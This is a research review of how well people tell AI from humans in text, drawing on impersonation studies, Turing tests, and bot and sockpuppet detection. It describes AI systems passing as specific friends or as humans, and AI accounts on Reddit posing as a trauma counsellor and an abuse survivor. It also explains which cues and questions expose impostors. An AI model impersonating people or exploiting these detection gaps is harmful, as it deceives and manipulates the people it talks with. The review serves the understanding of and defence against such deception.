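Here the AI has to pass as a particular person to readers who know that person, which is a separate matter from passing as a human stranger. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 participants held three-minute text chats with someone they knew or with an AI imitating that person. The AIs imitated 12 people in all. Participants knew the study's purpose, and after each chat they rated their partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human).

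The most convincing AI was a small open model that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on the person's own messages and given a searchable memory of their past conversations. Participants took it for the real person in 44.44% of chats. The figure was 25% for the best general-purpose model, which worked from instructions and a sample chat and had the same kind of memory, and about 5% for another. The main giveaway of the general-purpose models was excessive enthusiasm and polish.

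Participants recognised the real person as human in only 70.53% of chats, so they mistook a friend or relative for an AI nearly 30% of the time. Combined with the 44.44% rate at which the best imitation passed as human, this gives a d' of about 0.7, against 1.2 for the best general model. If half the chats had been genuine, participants facing the best imitation would have been right about 63% of the time.

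Shi and colleagues also varied the topic. Some chats started from an impersonal prompt, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and others from a personal one, such as a favourite holiday. The average ratings for the real people and for the fine-tuned model, with and without its memory, were:

| Who was writing | Impersonal topics | Personal topics |
|---|---|---|
| The real person | 4.39 | 5.05 |
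| Fine-tuned AI without memory | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| Fine-tuned AI with memory | 3.19 | 4.17 |

When the AI had no memory, personal topics made the real person easier to recognise but not the AI, so the gap between their ratings grew from 0.9 to about 1.6 points. Giving the AI a memory cut the gap on personal topics back to 0.9, as one would expect if shared knowledge protects people only while the impostor lacks it. However, the AI's ratings have standard errors of nearly 0.3, so the pattern is only suggestive.

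Much of the model's success still came from imitating style. Without any memory, the fine-tuned model passed as the real person in 42% of chats, only two percentage points less than with memory. Participants were also better at detecting the AI if they often texted the person it was imitating, while friends and even siblings who rarely did so struggled. Someone who often phones her niece but seldom texts her may know her well and still have little idea how she types.

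Asking the partner whether it was an AI rarely worked, but asking about that week's news or the partner's surroundings did, because the models had no access to current information. These questions are probably much less useful now that AI systems can search the web, and they would never have exposed a human impostor.

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared acquaintances with strangers. The researchers built several AI imitations of one volunteer from about ten years of the volunteer's private messages. They then wrote questions on daily life and personal opinions, and asked judges to rank the volunteer's real answer and the AI answers by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and five were strangers who saw only a basic profile.

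The friends put the real answer first more often than any of the imitations. The strangers preferred some AI answers to the real one. They couldn't recognise the volunteer, so they chose whatever sounded most like a person with that profile, and the real answer needn't be the most typical. Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where tone matters, and looking up old messages helped most with opinions, the same pattern as in *IMPersona*. However, the study had only one volunteer and 12 judges, who couldn't ask questions. The very small p-values were calculated as if each comparison were separate evidence, although the same few people made all of them.

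Wellyanto and colleagues also put an AI into their game. It imitated the paper's lead author for 20 of his friends, all men, who had known him for two to 13 years. The system used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model since retired, along with ten years of his messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. The friends expected an impostor but not an AI.

In ten rounds, the AI and another friend both posed as the author, and the judge chose the AI seven times. In 20 other rounds, the AI competed with the author himself, and judges chose the author 13 times and the AI seven. Chance could explain both results, so the experiment doesn't establish that the AI was a better impostor than his friends, or that his friends could tell it from him. Judges who could pick the author 75% of the time would need at least 15 correct rounds out of 20 to show that they did better than chance, and would fall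 short in nearly four experiments out of ten. The author was also answering two chats at once, which may have made him seem less like himself.

Several judges thought that the AI overdid the author's habits. It used too many emojis, opened with the same greeting three times, and started a chat with a catchphrase he usually saves for the end. The schoolchildren who suspected an adult in the Lancaster chatroom had noticed a similar overuse of text-speak. When one judge called the imitation incompetent, the AI did not react, though he was sure that his friend would have pushed back. When asked directly afterwards, six of the 20 judges said they had suspected an AI.

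One judge picked the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where the friends had held a bachelor party. The AI was given the same exchange but did not use it. In general, it seldom made things up, but it also rarely used real biographical details, even when the old messages contained them. This may be partly because its instructions told it to stay on topic.

These systems all used models well behind today's best, so a current model could probably do better with the same data.

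### When the impostor has the messages

A thief who writes to Maya's aunt from Maya's account can usually read everything the two have said to each other there. Unlike the impostors in the experiments, he also appears under the right name, and the aunt has had no warning.

A test question is useful only if Maya is much more likely than an impostor to answer it correctly. Suppose, for illustration, that the aunt thinks the message is equally likely to come from Maya or a stranger, and asks which café they went to at Easter. If Maya would remember 95% of the time and a stranger without the messages would guess correctly 5% of the time, a right answer lowers the chance that the aunt is dealing with a stranger from 50% to 5%. If the stranger can search the conversation and finds the café 90% of the time, a right answer lowers that chance only to 49%. The aunt can't tell that the check has stopped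 working, and because of the probing effect she will probably feel reassured anyway.

Dabbour and Somayaji assessed how hard each kind of clue would be to exploit for an attacker with plenty of data. They rated birthdays, nicknames and major life events as easy to look up and use. Habits, preferences, small outings, texting style and speed of reply would take more analysis. Only a full model of someone's personality seemed hard to copy. By their analysis, the shared facts that judges used most are generally easier to exploit than behaviour. They also thought in 2020 that convincing artificial imitation of a particular person was "not a near-term threat". Five years later, the best system in *IMPersona* passed as someone the reader knew in 44% of chats.

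Their game gives a small preview of the problem, since the experimenter could see the session's earlier chats. In one couple's session, the judge accepted 12 of the 13 genuine requests but caught only 4 of the 8 fakes. The experimenter fooled the judge by pasting in the partner's last sentence word for word, which the judge put down to a fault in the game, and by reusing a fact about disliking sushi. But when the experimenter asked the judge, who didn't drink coffee, to drink some "for me", the judge declined. The experimenter knew about the coffee but used that fact in a way the partner wouldn't have.

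That kind of mistake may explain why some hijackers fail despite having the archive. Dabbour and Somayaji say that they and people they know have received requests for money from hijacked social media accounts, and that the fraud was obvious even though the thieves drew on old chats. However, these are only the cases they noticed, which would not include a successful impostor. The evidence from AI suggests such mistakes will become rarer as models get better at finding the right memory and using it in the right place.

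More systems now have access to these archives. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that the other people in those conversations get no notice and can't opt out. The lead author's own archive included 2,949 other people. Even if Maya's aunt is careful with her own accounts, her half of their conversation could be exposed through Maya's.

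It is safer to ask about something neither of them has ever written down, such as what an uncle said at dinner. A thief can't look that up unless it appears in a photo caption or a message to someone else. But the aunt would have to be sure the conversation never came up in a text, which people don't keep track of, and Maya may have forgotten it. Even without trick questions, participants in *IMPersona* took the real person for a machine in nearly three chats out of ten, so a wrong answer is a reason to call Maya on a number the aunt already has, not proof that the writer is a thief.

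## Can people tell an AI from a human in text?

Someone who gets a message from a stranger has no shared memories or old messages to compare it with, so the writing itself is the only evidence of whether the stranger is a human or an AI. In experiments, people's accuracy has ranged from worse than chance to 97%, depending on who was judging, what they knew and what instructions the AI had. Judging a finished text is also a different task from questioning the writer.

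### Judging a single text

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments in which 4,600 people read self-descriptions of the kind found on job sites, dating apps and Airbnb. Real users had written some of them, and language models older than ChatGPT, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, had written the rest. In the three main experiments, readers correctly identified whether the author was a person or an AI 50–52% of the time. Neither a cash reward for accuracy nor immediate feedback on each answer helped.

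Readers still agreed with one another slightly more often than chance, so they must have shared some ideas about how a machine writes. To identify those ideas, Jakesch and colleagues compared the features that led readers to answer "AI" with the features that were actually more common in AI texts.

| Feature of the text | Readers took it as a sign of | It was really a sign of |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense or repetition | AI | AI |
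| Conversational words | A human | A human |
| Grammatical mistakes | AI | A human |
| Long words and rare word pairs | AI | A human |
| Contractions | A human | AI |
| "I" and "my", family topics | A human | Neither |
| Greater length, talk about the past | A human | Neither |

Jakesch and colleagues found some valid signs of authorship that readers underused, whereas the main problem in detecting lies seems to be a shortage of valid signs. They asked other people to mark texts that were repetitive or made no sense. A rule based on those marks identified the author 58.8% of the time, against 51.7% for readers who judged authorship directly. The gain was modest, so the signs were weak as well as underused.

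Because readers tend to make the same mistakes, their judgments are also predictable. Jakesch and colleagues trained software on readers' answers and used it to select AI texts likely to seem human. In three follow-up experiments, readers called these texts human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for texts written by people. Readers can also misjudge AI texts that were not selected this way. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a poetry study in which readers correctly judged whether the author was human or AI only 46.6% of the time and preferred the rhythm and beauty of the AI poems.

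### Readers who write with AI every day

People who spend much of their working day with AI prose recognise it far more often than others do. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half the articles came from publications such as the Associated Press and Scientific American, and the other half were AI-written counterparts with the same titles and subtitles. The freelancers labelled each article as human or AI and explained each decision in a paragraph.

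Four of the nine readers never used AI or used it only for things other than writing. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, for a d' of about 0.1. Their confidence still averaged 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. The other five often wrote or edited with AI. They caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones, for a d' of more than 3. Russell and colleagues had found one of these five by accident in a first trial, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, who did about as well.

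Inexperienced readers suspected any unusual word or neutral tone, and expected humans to have better grammar than AI. Experienced readers looked for words that AI overuses (such as "testament" and "crucial"), formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They also knew that humans make more grammatical mistakes.

Russell and colleagues then made the task harder for the five experienced readers, with a different company's model, with paraphrasing, with OpenAI's newer reasoning model o1-Pro, and finally with o1-Pro articles "humanised" to hide the usual signs. These are the shares of AI articles that the readers caught:

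| Source of the AI articles | Average reader | Weakest reader | Majority vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 87% | 100% |
| o1-Pro | 79% | 17% | 97% |
| o1-Pro, humanised | 74% | 0% | 100% |

The five readers' combined vote got 299 of 300 articles right, matching the best software detector in the comparison, and never flagged a human-written article as AI. Their average detection rate fell on articles by o1-Pro because one reader, who had done well until then, took informal writing as proof of a human author. The other four still caught at least 87% of those articles. Their skill carried over to one newer generation of models, but o1-Pro dates from 2024, and these results can't show how the same people would do against the much stronger models released since.

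The experiment's conditions also made detection easier. Readers had a whole article to examine and were paid to look for AI in it, while a fraudulent text message may be two lines long. Even the experts would raise many false alarms where AI text is rare. If GPT-4o wrote 1% of articles, only about 22% of the articles a typical expert flagged would be AI-written.

### When nobody mentions AI

The press reported in 2026 that people rarely suspect AI in personal messages, based on work by Zhu and Molnar. In their first experiment, readers imagined getting an email in which "Alex" thanked a friend, applied for a job as a nanny or data analyst, or gave feedback on a project. They rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence. Alex's average score on a combined scale was 0.39 when readers knew that Alex wrote the email, 0.43 when they were told nothing, 0.13 when told that it might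 be AI, and −0.94 when told that it was.

Zhu and Molnar used these averages to estimate how likely the warned readers thought AI authorship was. If an uncertain reader's impression is a mixture of the two certain ones, weighted by probability, then

$$p_{AI} = \frac{I_U - I_H}{I_{AI} - I_H} = \frac{0.13 - 0.39}{-0.94 - 0.39} \approx 0.19$$

where I is the average impression of readers who were uncertain (U), sure of a human (H) or sure of an AI (AI). Zhu and Molnar consider 19% too trusting, because 46% of the participants had themselves used AI on a message in the past two weeks. That doesn't quite follow. Someone who used it once in a fortnight wrote most of their messages alone, so 19% might be a fair guess about any one email. The stronger result concerns the readers who were told nothing, whose ratings left no room for suspicion at all.

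The published version adds a second experiment, done seven months later with 654 people, which had the same result. The scenarios included a text apologising for a cancelled dinner and an online dating profile, according to Dolan (2026) in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, an article for the news site PsyPost. People who often used AI for their own messages were no more likely to suspect it in other people's, which surprised Molnar. People may therefore not use the skill that Russell and colleagues measured until somebody asks them to.

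Both experiments used imaginary situations, and Zhu and Molnar inferred suspicion from ratings of the sender, so they may have missed readers who wondered about AI but rated the sender generously anyway. In some places, people do suspect AI without being prompted. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined Amazon reviews that accuse books about AI of being machine-written, but it is unclear how many of the reviewers were right.

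### Questioning a machine

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and decides which is which. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran a version with a split screen and a five-minute limit. Every judge knew that one player was a person and the other an AI.

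According to *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the study, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a shy young person familiar with internet culture, and 36% of the time when it wasn't given a character. They picked GPT-4o, which also had no character, 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s (23%).

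Judges picked the AI as the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time, a d' of about −0.9. Judges who couldn't tell the two apart would have been right half the time, so these judges did notice a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that most judges made small talk and tended to believe a player was human if they made small typing errors, didn't know something, or answered directly and informally. A real person who writes carefully and knows a lot would be at a disadvantage on all of these.

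Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, got almost the opposite result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They set no time limit, put the players in separate rooms and let everyone practise first. Of 37 judges, 36 identified GPT-4-Turbo as the AI, after an average of 14 minutes.

The researchers also ran the game on which Turing based his test, in which a man poses as a woman and the judge chooses between him and a real woman. Only 16 of 37 judges (43%) chose correctly, no better than guessing, though these games lasted 24 minutes on average. (One sentence in the results swaps the two games, but the abstract and the statistics agree with the figures given here.) By Turing's standard, a machine does well if it fools judges as often as the man does, but GPT-4-Turbo fooled one judge and the men fooled 21. For catfishing, the men's results matter at least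 as much as the machine's, because they show how well an ordinary untrained person can pass as another sex in text, even with a judge trying to catch them.

### Why the Turing tests disagree

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other researchers found machines so convincing. Here are the results side by side, with a person always present for comparison:

| AI | Character in its instructions | Time | Judges who identified the AI |
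|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 5 minutes | 79% |
| GPT-4.5 | None | 5 minutes | 64% |
| GPT-4.5 | Young, informal | 5 minutes | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Young, informal | 5 minutes | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Young, informal | 15 minutes | 44% |
| GPT-5 | Young, informal | 15 minutes | 41% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Student, formal | No limit | 97% |

The 15-minute rows come from a repeat of Jones and Bergen's test with 205 new participants. Tripling the time made no difference to how often judges recognised Llama, an open model from Meta. In Temtsin's own games, judges were no more accurate in longer conversations than in shorter ones, and they were right in all four that ended within five minutes. This is weak evidence about the effect of time, because judges stopped when they felt sure, so the hard cases probably ran longer. But *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), in which people read simulated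 group discussions, also found no significant effect of length. Time alone probably explains little of the gap.

The instructions matter much more. Under the same time limit, giving GPT-4.5 a character to play raised the share of judges it fooled from about a third to nearly three quarters. Temtsin's GPT-4-Turbo also had a character, but its instructions called for formal language, which judges in Jones and Bergen's test associated with machines. A character can also lead judges to excuse failings. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and Temtsin and colleagues suspect that the judges made allowances for him.

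Newer models do better without a character, as the first two rows show, but GPT-5 fooled fewer judges than GPT-4.5. Either the extra ten minutes helped the judges or GPT-5 was less convincing in conversation, and the experiment can't separate the two. Every model in the table is now out of date. Whether the newest ones would do better depends partly on how well they play a character, and a more capable model isn't necessarily better at that.

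Judges should do better when they can compare the bot with a real person. In the online game Human or Not, described by Wellyanto and colleagues, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with one partner, either a person or a bot. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games but in only 60% of those against bots, so they must have been right more than 68% of the time about humans. That puts d' at 0.7 or higher. By the formula for paired choices, judges with a d' of 0.7 would pick out the bot about 69% of the time if they chatted with a bot and a human side by side.

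In an earlier five-minute test by Jones and colleagues, also with one partner at a time, judges recognised GPT-4o in only 24% of 63 games when it played a cheeky young character. In the paired test, judges recognised it 79% of the time. The paired test both added a second partner and removed the character, so this comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

The questions judges ask may matter too. Undergraduates at UC San Diego identified GPT-4.5 in character 31% of the time, against 24% for people recruited online. The UC San Diego paper suggests that the students could test each other on campus details, though a gap that small could be due to chance. The same advantage may have been much larger at Canterbury, where the judges and human players all came from the university and the AI claimed to be a student there. A judge could have exposed it by asking about a lecture theatre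 or a bus route. This is a guess about why 36 of 37 succeeded, but it fits the experiments with friends, in which shared knowledge exposed impostors.

Judges at Canterbury didn't need expertise to identify the AI, since Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer science and philosophy students from judging. People who use AI regularly are better at spotting AI-written articles, and they might also be better at spotting an AI that is playing a character, but none of these tests compared them with other judges.

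### Teammates nobody suspected

All of these judges were trying to spot a machine, but the participants in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) were not. Groups of three spent ten minutes in a text chat on one of three tasks: ranking items for survival in the cold, debating a dilemma about a self-driving car, or inventing a film plot. Some groups included one or two AI teammates, which had ordinary first names and were either supportive or argumentative. The participants knew they would be working with other people online, but not that any of them might be an AI.

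The researchers asked only afterwards whether each teammate was human or AI, and allowed "not sure" as an answer. The 786 participants made 1,572 judgements. They judged 31.7% of the AI teammates to be AI, and 27.6% of the human teammates. Their d' was 0.117, with a plausible range from just below zero to 0.26, so they had little or no ability to tell the two apart, about the same as Russell's inexperienced readers. They rated AI teammates as slightly less human (5.1 against 5.4 on a 7-point scale), but this hardly affected their verdicts.

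Yan and colleagues also report that participants were uniformly poor at detection, with no minority of good detectors and no link between accuracy and knowledge of AI. The design can't really support that conclusion, because each person judged only two teammates, which is far too few to measure individual skill. The participants could easily have included a few people as good as Russell's experts.

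The chats did contain evidence of who was an AI. When Yan and colleagues trained a statistical model on the wording and timing of the messages, it picked out the AI in about 95% of groups with two humans and one AI, where guessing would give 33%. The AI teammates used fewer function words (such as "the" and "of"), a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone. They also scored higher on a measure of conversational style, which participants took as a sign of a human. In Jakesch's profiles, conversational words had been a valid sign of a human author. Participants were more likely to suspect teammates who replied quickly, but reply speed did not indicate who was an AI. Unlike the participants, the model learned from transcripts labelled with the right answers, all involving AI agents built to the same design. Its accuracy shows that these agents left traces, but a differently designed agent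 might leave others.

*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) also found that people had little ability to detect AI teammates, but it and the 2026 paper are almost certainly two analyses of one experiment and should count once. The earlier paper analysed 905 people recruited in August and September 2025, and the 2026 paper enrolled 905 before exclusions. Both describe the same tasks, teammate names and pilot study, in which 15 people gave the agents an average humanness rating of 5.43. The earlier paper also reports how the AI teammates affected the group. Argumentative ones made people feel less safe about speaking up and lowered the quality of discussion, regardless of how well participants could detect AI.

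Even this experiment probably overstates what happens in ordinary life, because the question at the end put the possibility of AI into everyone's head. Someone chatting with a new online friend has to think of it unaided. If s is the share of people who do, and H is the share of those who then recognise the machine, then

$$\text{share who notice} = s \times H$$

None of these experiments directly measured s, the share of people who suspect an AI. The nearest figure comes from the game in which an AI posed as a friend, where 6 of 20 judges said afterwards that they had suspected one. Those judges were expecting a human impostor, so they were more alert than most people. If s is 30%, even the Canterbury judges' 97% success rate would mean that only 29% of people noticed the AI, and the 27% rate for GPT-4.5 in character would mean 8%. Both success rates (H) are probably too high as well, because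 those judges had a real person to compare with. Getting better at recognising AI prose raises H but not necessarily s. In Zhu and Molnar's experiments, the people who used AI most were no quicker than anyone else to wonder whether a message came from one.

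## How well do people spot sockpuppets, trolls and bots on social platforms?

A social media account gives a reader more evidence than a single message or a short chat. It usually has a posting history, a list of friends or followers, a pattern of activity over the day, and replies from people who may or may not know the owner. A reader who suspects that one person runs two accounts can also compare them. Some of this evidence is hard to fake, which makes it what Donath calls an assessment signal. Faking ten years of conversations with old classmates, for example, would take much longer than writing a false biography, or require many accomplices.

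Most people read a post, glance at the name and picture, and never look at this evidence. The experiments vary widely in how much of it they show participants, and their results vary accordingly.

### Whole profiles and pooled votes

In *Social Turing Tests*, Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues (2013) showed 1,341 testers nearly complete public profiles from Facebook and Renren, then China's largest social network, and asked them to mark each one real or fake. Testers could see the basic information, wall messages and photo albums. The 84 "experts" were computer science professors and students, 198 testers were communications undergraduates, and the rest were crowd workers who earned about a cent per profile.

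Half of the Chinese experts got at least 90% right, while half of the Chinese and Indian crowd workers got 65% or less. Every group believed fakes more often than it doubted real people. Wang and colleagues then pooled the answers, treating a profile as fake if at least half of a group's testers had called it fake:

| Testers | Profiles | Real profiles wrongly flagged | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
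| Chinese experts | Renren | 0% | 3% |
| Chinese crowd workers | Renren | 0% | 63% |
| US experts | Facebook, US | 0% | 9.4% |
| US students | Facebook, US | 2% | 6.3% |
| US crowd workers | Facebook, US | 2% | 18.7% |
| Indian experts | Facebook, India | 0% | 16% |
| Indian crowd workers | Facebook, India | 0% | 50% |

Pooling almost eliminated false accusations, but it didn't stop the Chinese crowd workers from missing most of the fakes. The reason is that a majority vote exaggerates whatever most individuals already tend to say. If n judges decide independently, and each calls a particular account fake with probability p, the chance that a majority does so is

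$$P_{\text{majority}} = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Adding judges to a majority vote protects real accounts, but it helps catch a fake only if each judge is more likely than not to spot it. Suppose each judge independently flags a real account 20% of the time and a convincing fake 40% of the time. A majority of five judges flags the real account 6% of the time and the convincing fake 32% of the time. With 15 judges, those rates fall to 0.4% and 21%. If each judge has a 60% chance of catching an easier fake, five judges catch it 68% of the time and 15 catch it 79% of the time.

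Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran simulations on their data. After about four votes, extra votes did little to reduce false alarms. The share of fakes missed stayed flat among American workers and rose slightly among Chinese and Indian workers.

Choosing more accurate workers helped more than adding workers. When Wang and colleagues dropped everyone who scored below 70%, the remaining workers missed no more than about 10% of the fakes. However, the researchers used the same answers to choose the workers and to score them, which makes the result look better than it should. They also simulated a system that passes disputed profiles to the most accurate workers. It missed fewer than 1% of fakes and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of real profiles, with an average of six votes per profile.

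Some of the best evidence came from other users. Several Chinese experts said they had recognised fakes from wall messages such as "do I know you?" or from people asking why the account had sent them a friend request. Someone who gets a friend request can use this evidence only if the profile is open and they read it.

This was probably an easy test. Renren had already caught its fakes, and the researchers found the Facebook ones by looking for profile pictures that appeared elsewhere on the web, then waiting to see which accounts disappeared. The real American profiles averaged 185 photos, and the fakes 10. An impostor can now generate pictures that exist nowhere else. In Copenhagen Business School's *Can you spot the bots?* (2023), 375 people judged real and artificially generated Twitter accounts. They couldn't tell the two kinds apart, and thought the generated accounts less likely to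 be fake than the genuine ones.

### Judging one Twitter account at a time

People do worse when they see less of the profile. Kats and Sharif (2022), in *I Have No Idea What a Social Bot Is*, showed 297 people screenshots of 20 Twitter accounts, half of them bots, with a couple of recent tweets each. Participants got 68.3% right. They missed 40% of the bots and wrongly flagged 23% of the other accounts, which gives a d' of about 1.0 and a c of +0.24. That d' is far above the average of 0.24 that Bond and DePaulo found for strangers' lies, but no participant got all 20 accounts right.

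The kind of bot made a large difference. Kats and Sharif fitted a statistical model to the answers, and for a typical young participant it gives these chances of a correct verdict:

| Account | Chance of a correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Real organisation | 76% |
| Bot posting dating scams | 72% |
| Bot posting technical scams | 64% |
| Political bot | 59% |
| Fake follower | 37% |

Fake followers are made to inflate follower counts, so they probably give a reader little to judge. The dating-scam bots were the easiest to catch, but there were only two of them, and they advertised to everyone. A romance scammer who writes privately to one person leaves much less in public view.

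Kats and Sharif repeated the study with 139 volunteers from a global software company. The volunteers missed fewer bots than the first group (34%) but wrongly flagged more of the other accounts (31%), for a d' of about 0.9. They were more suspicious but no better at telling the accounts apart. Reading a short definition of a bot halfway through the test didn't help people overall, though fuller training such as the Spot the Troll quiz may do more.

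Kenny and colleagues (2022), in *Duped by Bots*, had people judge 50 Twitter personas and analysed the answers with signal detection theory. They too found modest sensitivity and a tendency to answer "human". People with more social media experience did worse, and those who scored higher on analytical reasoning did better. People were also better at judging accounts whose politics they opposed. These findings were exploratory and need repeating. Kats and Sharif's results lend some support to the finding on experience. Their heavy Twitter users did no better than anyone else on Twitter accounts, although heavy Reddit users did somewhat better.

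In *Duped by Bots*, Kenny and colleagues had no independent record of which accounts were bots, so they relied on the agreement of two machine-learning models. Such models often disagree. In *Insights into elections*, an analysis of tweets about the 2018 US midterms, three detection tools flagged 254,492 accounts between them, but all three agreed on only eight. Some of Kenny's participants may therefore have been marked wrong for correct answers, which would make people look worse at spotting bots than they are.

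### How investigators link sockpuppets

A person usually runs a sockpuppet account, so looking for signs of a machine won't expose it. Each account may also look normal by itself, and the evidence is in how the accounts relate to each other.

On Wikipedia, an editor who suspects sockpuppetry can open an investigation and list edits that link the accounts. Two accounts might push the same change to the same article or share an odd turn of phrase, or one might appear just after administrators block the other. A small group of vetted volunteers, called checkusers, can also look up the internet addresses and browser details behind recent edits, which ordinary editors can't see. These records aren't conclusive, since a family or a university may share an address and a careful sockpuppeteer can hide theirs, so investigators weigh them together with the accounts' behaviour. Reddit's volunteer moderators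 can't see such records and must compare behaviour or ask the company.

Kumar, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *An Army of Me*, studied sockpuppets in nine online discussion communities. The researchers identified sockpuppets mainly by finding accounts that repeatedly posted from the same internet address in the same discussion within a short time. Compared with ordinary users, sockpuppets started fewer discussions, wrote shorter posts and used "I" more. Two accounts with the same owner were more likely than other pairs to appear in the same discussion at the same time, though this is partly a result of how the researchers identified them. Some owners posed as several different people and had their accounts support each other, while others made little effort to hide the connection.

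Kumar and colleagues then trained software on these differences. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.68 at telling whether a single account was a sockpuppet, and 0.91 at telling whether two accounts had the same owner. Someone reading one thread faces the first, harder task, because they have no particular reason to compare two accounts. They also have less information than the software had, since they see only a few comments from each account. The Usenet readers could recognise a notorious poster by his favourite words because they had met him before under other names.

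The wording of a single post is weak evidence of whether its author is genuine, even for professionals who have studied thousands of posts. *Framing Influence*, a 2026 dissertation, analysed tweets by Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose staff posed as Americans online. The rhetorical features most typical of the Russian accounts were also common in genuine American political speech. The dissertation concludes that platforms can't safely use wording alone to decide which accounts to remove.

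### The undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who shifts their view. In April 2025 the forum's moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there for months. The accounts claimed false identities, including a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. These personas are category deceptions, and they would have been impersonation even if a researcher had written the comments.

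*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft by the researchers who ran the experiment, covers November 2024 to March 2025. Their AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts, and 478 were left to analyze after the researchers discarded deleted posts. The comments earned deltas, which users award when a comment changes their view, 9–18% of the time, depending on the version of the system, compared with about 3% for other people's direct replies. According to the draft, users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments."

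That is weaker evidence than it seems. Unlike Yan, Jin and colleagues in their teammate experiment, the researchers didn't ask anyone whether they had wondered about AI, so they could count only suspicions that people voiced. The forum also discourages people from voicing them. In *META* (2025), the CMV Mod Team's announcement, the moderators had to explain that Rule 3 would not stop members from discussing the fake accounts in that thread. A member who had suspected a commenter earlier might have kept quiet or messaged the moderators privately. The announcement mentions no such messages, and it indicates that the moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers wrote to them in March.

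Reddit's systems did better than its users, though they missed many accounts. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, spam filters had blocked 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts, which fits the 13 that the moderators listed as still active. Blocking may also have hidden some comments before many people could read them and become suspicious. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* also reported Reddit's statement that it had detected many of the accounts. Although Reddit detected these accounts, 404 Media later quoted its chief legal officer as writing that neither the company nor the moderators had known about the experiment beforehand.

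The researchers told the moderators that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission, that members had not agreed to take part, and that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the university's ethics commission again. The commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the accounts also broke Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

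Despite its ethical problems, the experiment is one of the few real-world tests of undisclosed AI accounts. Members argued with the comments and awarded them deltas, and there is no sign that anyone publicly questioned the writer's identity. It is not known how many had private doubts.

### Combining people with software

La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, analysed a five-day experiment on a private imitation of a social network. Participants knew that there were bots and could earn a bonus for finding them. The network had 80 bot accounts and 225 accounts for recruited participants, of whom 86 were active. The bots promoted positions on subjects such as a wealth tax and the safety of genetically modified food. They had learned by trial and error in simulations to spread their message without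 triggering a software detector. At the end of each day, participants reported any accounts they thought were bots, and nobody told them whether they were right.

Participants never reported 38 of the 80 bots, and they didn't improve over the five days. La Gatta and colleagues scored individuals by F1, which combines precision P and hit rate H:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PH}{P+H}$$

Men averaged an F1 score of 0.45 and women 0.44. Someone who reported all 305 accounts would have scored 0.42, catching every bot with a precision of 26%.

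Accounts reported more often were more likely to be bots. Bots made up 47% of the accounts that participants reported once, 63% of those reported twice and 86% of the seven reported four times. When La Gatta and colleagues gave more weight to participants who had done better, the precision of the group's verdicts rose from 58% to 67%, but the group still caught only about half the bots. A real platform could weight reports this way only if it regularly checked whether its users' reports were correct.

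The human reports did add something to the software's verdicts:

| Method | Precision | Bots caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' weighted reports | 67% | 51% | 65% |
| Best combination of software detectors | 83% | 68% | 78% |
| The same combination plus participants' reports | 87% | 68% | 80% |

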